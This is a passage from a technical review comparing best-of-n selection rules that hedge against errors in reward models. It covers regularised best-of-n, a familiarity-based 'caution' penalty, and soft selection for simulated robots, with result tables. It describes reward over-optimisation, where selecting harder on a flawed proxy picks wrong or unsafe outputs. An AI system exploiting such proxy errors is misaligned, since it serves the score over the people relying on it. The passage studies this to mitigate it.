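The rules above change how the choice depends on the scores. Another approach changes the scores themselves, then returns the candidate with the highest adjusted score. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) proposed an early example, regularised best-of-n, in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*. It adds a bonus to each score, proportional to the answer's average similarity in meaning to the other candidates. The rule is ordinary best-of-n when there is no bonus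 and returns the most typical candidate when the bonus is very large.

Jinnai and colleagues tested a form of hedged selection with up to 128 samples per prompt and three proxy reward models, whose rank correlations with the gold reward model were only 0.32 to 0.40. The method outperformed best-of-n in most settings. Penalising KL divergence instead seldom helped, because two sentences with nearly the same meaning can have very different probabilities. The size of the method's bonus needed tuning, but tuning it on as few as ten prompts with gold rewards was enough to beat best-of-n.

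*From Curiosity to Caution*, a 2026 paper by Yu, Wu and Block, measures unfamiliarity using the reward model's internal activations. The researchers train a small network to reproduce one layer's activations on ordinary answers from the language model. Training requires prompts but no ratings. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar answers, and their rule, called caution, uses its squared error to set the penalty.

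The test of caution used a language model with 3 billion parameters and the OASST reward model. The small network was trained only on GSM8K, so MATH-500 (500 harder mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (a varied set of reasoning tasks) tested it on questions outside its training data. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any n up to 512, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Task | Reward score alone | Familiarity alone | Caution (both) |
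|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution's peak accuracy was 3.3 points higher than that of ordinary best-of-n, and its accuracy at n = 512 was 9.6 points higher. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is larger because it compares caution's peak with the final accuracy of best-of-n. The table shows that caution's accuracy fell 1.5 points after its peak, although the paper describes it as rising throughout.

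Ignoring the reward model worked best on the other two tasks. Every rule gives the same result at n = 1, because there is only one answer to choose, so an ordinary answer to a BIG-Bench Hard question was right at most about 17% of the time. Always choosing the most familiar of 512 answers raised this to 22%. On these tasks, the penalty was therefore a better guide to good answers than the reward model, as well as a sign of where the reward model might be wrong.

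Formatting may explain part of the gain. In one example, the answer OASST scored highest out of 1,000 was long and wrong and ignored the required format. Caution moved it to 996th place. In another example, caution moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. A measure of familiarity learned from a model's usual answers can easily pick up a preference for their format, and that preference may help less on tasks without a usual format.

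The penalty needs to fit the reward model's weaknesses. When the small network learned to reproduce random features instead of the reward model's own, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 75%, compared with 81% for caution. A larger network reproduced the reward model's activations more accurately but selected slightly worse answers, probably because it reproduced the activations for unfamiliar answers too well.

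These results are evidence for using information about how reliable the scores are. Caution uses this information without spreading probability across outputs. Like the variance penalties in reinforcement learning, it assumes that uncertain scores tend to be too high.

### Robot policies

In a November 2026 study, Khattar and colleagues tested soft best-of-n on simulated robots controlled by a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. At each decision, the model generates up to 75 short movement sequences, and a verifier simulates each one and scores it for safety and progress. The robot executes the chosen sequence for five control steps, then the process repeats, up to 40 times per episode.

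The 60 cases include moving objects past obstacles and working near simulated human hands. The researchers gave the verifier one of three errors: random noise of 10 centimetres in the predicted object positions, a simulated arm that responds too weakly to commands, or one that responds too strongly. Because they controlled the errors, they could rescore each choice with the correct simulation.

Taking the top score still helped slightly on average. Across the three errors, choosing from 75 proposals instead of one raised the share of episodes completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and reduced safety violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect verifier and 75 proposals, 49.8% of episodes were completed safely and the violation rate was 4.5%. Results got worse for some groups of tasks. With the over-responsive arm, safe completion on the hardest tasks near people fell from 82% to 70% as the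 number of proposals rose from 30 to 75. The researchers chose these groups after seeing the results, so the declines show that over-optimisation can happen but not how common it is.

With more proposals, the verifier also had more chances to miss an unsafe action. The researchers replayed the same saved decisions with a rule that rejected every proposal the verifier predicted to be unsafe. Under position noise, the rule still chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions with five proposals and in 161 with 75. A filter that relies on the verifier's own predictions cannot remove these mistakes.

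Khattar and colleagues then divided the scores by their typical spread and applied soft best-of-n to the 75 proposals at four levels of sharpness, from 0.5 to 16. At a sharpness of 8, a proposal that scores one standard deviation higher than another is about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen. The table shows the settings they highlighted.

| Verifier error | Sharpness | Safe completion, top score / soft | Violations, top score / soft |
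|---|---|---|---|
| Position noise | 2 | 44.5% / 45.8% | 9.8% / 8.2% |
| Arm too weak | 16 | 48.7% / 53.0% | 7.8% / 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 8 | 47.8% / 52.2% | 9.5% / 7.2% |

These gains are modest and uncertain. Each cell covers 600 episodes, and if the episodes are treated as independent, the two larger gains in safe completion are each about 1.5 standard errors. Choosing the best of four settings on the same episodes also tends to overstate the gains, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. No setting was best for both safe completion and violations under every error. A sharpness of 0.5 lost most of the benefit of selection when the arm was too weak or too strong.

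Both of the larger results also exceed the 49.8% achieved by taking the top score from the perfect verifier. This could be chance, or it could mean that a five-step score imperfectly predicts success on the whole task, in which case softer selection might help even when the simulation is correct.

The researchers also changed how much weight the verifier gives to safety and to progress, following *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026). They fitted the weights to saved decisions for which they had the correct scores. In the group near people, 43 of 50 episodes then ended safely, compared with 34 for soft selection with the original weights. Across 57 cases held out from the fitting, the new weights raised safe completion slightly when the arm was too strong (from 52.3% to 53.9%) but lowered it when the arm was too weak (from 54.2% to 48.8%). The fitting for these two errors used only three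 cases, which may be too few. With position noise, the fitted safety weight was zero, and both safe completion and violations rose.

### The missing direct comparison

We found no test that compared variance-weighted allocation, quantilization and best-of-n on the same candidates. RAPO's test on sets of 16 candidates comes closer than the studies above because RAPO allocates probability according to error variances. Carey's experiments compared quantilizers with imitation and reinforcement learning, but each quantilizer was a separately trained network.

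One baseline in *AdaBoN* (2025) uses the variation in scores to decide how many answers to sample for each prompt, but still returns the top-scoring answer. It samples 90 answers to each of five prompts, then divides another 150 samples among the prompts in proportion to the standard deviation of their scores. This did about as well as giving every prompt the same number of samples. It differs from hedging against errors in the reward estimate because the standard deviation measures how much the answers to a prompt differ in score, not how reliable any one score is.

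Existing experiments have largely not tested whether a Markowitz allocation over outputs is useful. The ramp and soft best-of-n treat two candidates with the same score alike, even if their error variances differ. Caution distinguishes between them but returns only one candidate. None of the experiments estimates how errors are correlated across candidates, so they can't show whether an allocation that accounts for paraphrases or a shared bias towards long answers would do better.

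A fair test would give every rule the same error variances. It would include a rule that shrinks each score according to its reliability and picks the output with the highest adjusted score, along with a quantilizer that ranks candidates by the same adjusted scores. Every rule would be tuned equally, on prompts not used in the test.

Average accuracy doesn't show whether spreading probability makes a policy's average true reward steadier. To measure that, researchers would have to train the reward model repeatedly on fresh data, apply every rule to the same candidates each time, and compare how much that average varies under each rule. They would also need tasks with graded outcomes or rare, serious failures, because the rules' guarantees differ more there than on questions with one right answer.
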